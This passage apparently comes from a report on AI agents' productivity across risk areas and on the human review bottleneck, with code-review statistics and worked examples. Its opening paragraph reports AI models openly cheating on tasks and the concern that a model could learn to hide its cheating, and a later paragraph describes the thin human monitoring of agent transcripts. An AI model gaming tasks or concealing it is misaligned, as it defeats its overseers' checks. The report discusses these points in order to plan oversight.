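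Such rates depend on the model, the instructions and how hard people look. METR found open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If a future model cheated far less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its cheating. A team using agents should therefore keep some tests that the agents can't see, and shouldn't become less careful just because it detects less cheating.

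### More code than people can check

Software companies have used agents longer and more heavily than most research groups, so their experience is the best available guide to the checking bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

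Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that adopting the tools multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was only about 12% when someone started using AI, then grew with use. It doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request became larger.

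The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, these figures suggest that the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

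Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude and miss undiscovered security holes. They are also more reassuring for a company that can undo a bad change than for a team assessing whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

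Other studies also find weak human review of AI-assisted work, though the cause is less clear. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged open-source pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of pull requests with human review is typically 8 percentage points lower when they show traces of AI. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had coding agents, and later fell below 30%.

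Human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see about one in a million and would have little chance of noticing a problem that the automatic systems missed.

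The bottleneck also limits the final output of useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

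| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them.

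They explain the shrinking gains by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If agent output A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the agents' work raises output by 21%, and even unlimited agent work raises it by only 26%. But once agents produce ten times as much as before, doubling human effort almost doubles output. A director whose agents already produce more than people can read should therefore train or hire reviewers before buying more agents.

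### Attack and repair in cybersecurity

The evidence on how well agents attack computer systems, from the AI Security Institute's simulated networks and the Hugging Face incident, is stronger than the evidence on how well they defend them. Attack is also easier to measure, because the agent either gains control or doesn't. A repair has to fix the vulnerability without breaking anything else, and it protects nobody until people install it.

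Some indirect evidence on repair comes from He and colleagues, who estimate that developers at the company produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes with AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers sorted the changes mainly by their titles and had no record of which bugs threatened security. Some of the fixes may also repair new mistakes in AI-written code.

Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in projects the company had started since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This is discouraging for hospitals and water suppliers, whose old systems most need repair. The newer projects' more modern programming tools may partly explain the difference.

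Finding flaws faster can make people less safe for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of volunteers maintains a widely used program. People used to report 10 flaws a month, and the volunteers could check 12 repairs. Agents then raise reports to 40 a month and halve the time each check takes, so the volunteers can check 24. The backlog grows by 16 flaws a month, and an attacker with a similar agent can find the same ones. Two of the example team's cybersecurity people might do more good by checking and installing repairs than by searching for more flaws.

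### The pace of laboratory work

In biosecurity, agents can most easily take over computer work, such as surveying papers, writing analysis code and comparing designs for a trial. The AI Security Institute's October study examined this kind of ability by asking coding agents to rebuild biological software. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested beginners at the laboratory bench. Neither study estimates how much more productive agents make an experienced biologist.

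Physical experiments limit how much agents can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes two weeks to plan, six weeks to grow and test cells, and two weeks to analyse. If agents do the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the whole project takes 6.4 weeks instead of 10, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

A researcher who no longer spends four weeks at the computer could run several experiments at once, so output per person might rise by more than 1.6 times. This requires enough equipment and enough people to handle the samples. A biosecurity group with good agents may therefore gain more from an extra technician than from a better model. No experiment would finish sooner, though, which matters if a pandemic has already begun.

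### Forecasts and policy advice

Short-term forecasting is the easiest part of geopolitics to test, because the outcomes eventually become known. Forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gives it 50% scores 0.25. The team could put 100 questions about chip restrictions or summit agreements to an agent and to the team's specialists, then compare their average scores a year later.

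A good score would justify using the agent for warnings, but it would not show that the agent gives good policy advice. There is no accepted measure of policy quality that could serve the same purpose as Chen's benchmarks.

Agents can still save time on background work. The authors who graded the papers for Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by the agents' literature reviews but much less by their conclusions. One complained of "a huge leap" from a few failed tests to a general claim. A specialist has to catch the same mistake in a policy brief, because an official who relies on a false claim about another country's position may not ask the team for advice again.

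### How far each area can be automated

Alignment and cybersecurity are easier to automate than biosecurity and geopolitics, because more of their work happens on a computer and gives quick, checkable results. Tasks within one area can differ just as much in how easy they are to automate. In alignment, for example, an agent can spend a weekend searching for a way to fix sycophancy but can't yet be trusted to decide whether a new model is safe.

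The measured gains are also too small to justify reorganising the team. In the illustrative example, if agents multiply the team's output by 1.46 in every area and outsiders have no agents, the best split changes from 0/2/8/10 to about 3/2/6.5/8.5. With a multiplier of 1.3, it becomes about 2/2/7/9. If outsiders use the same agents, the best split does not change. Both multipliers come from software development, so they are only a rough guide to research.

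| Risk area | Work to delegate now | Who checks it | Best evidence | Can anyone state a multiplier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Experiments, code and searches for fixes to measurable failures | Hidden benchmarks and audits, then a researcher | Success on ten failures in Chen and colleagues; two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues | No |
| Cybersecurity | Finding flaws, drafting repairs and testing them | Automatic tests, then the people who maintain the software | Simulated attacks by the AI Security Institute; bug fixes in He and colleagues | Not for security; about 1.5 for pull requests at one company and 1.3 for software releases |
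| Biosecurity | Literature surveys, trial designs and data analysis | Biologists, often through a physical experiment | The trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested beginners using chatbots | No |
| Geopolitics | Background papers, short-term forecasts and code for verification tools | Specialists; later events for forecasts; attempts to cheat for verification | Indirect: good literature reviews but poor conclusions in Kirgis and colleagues | No |
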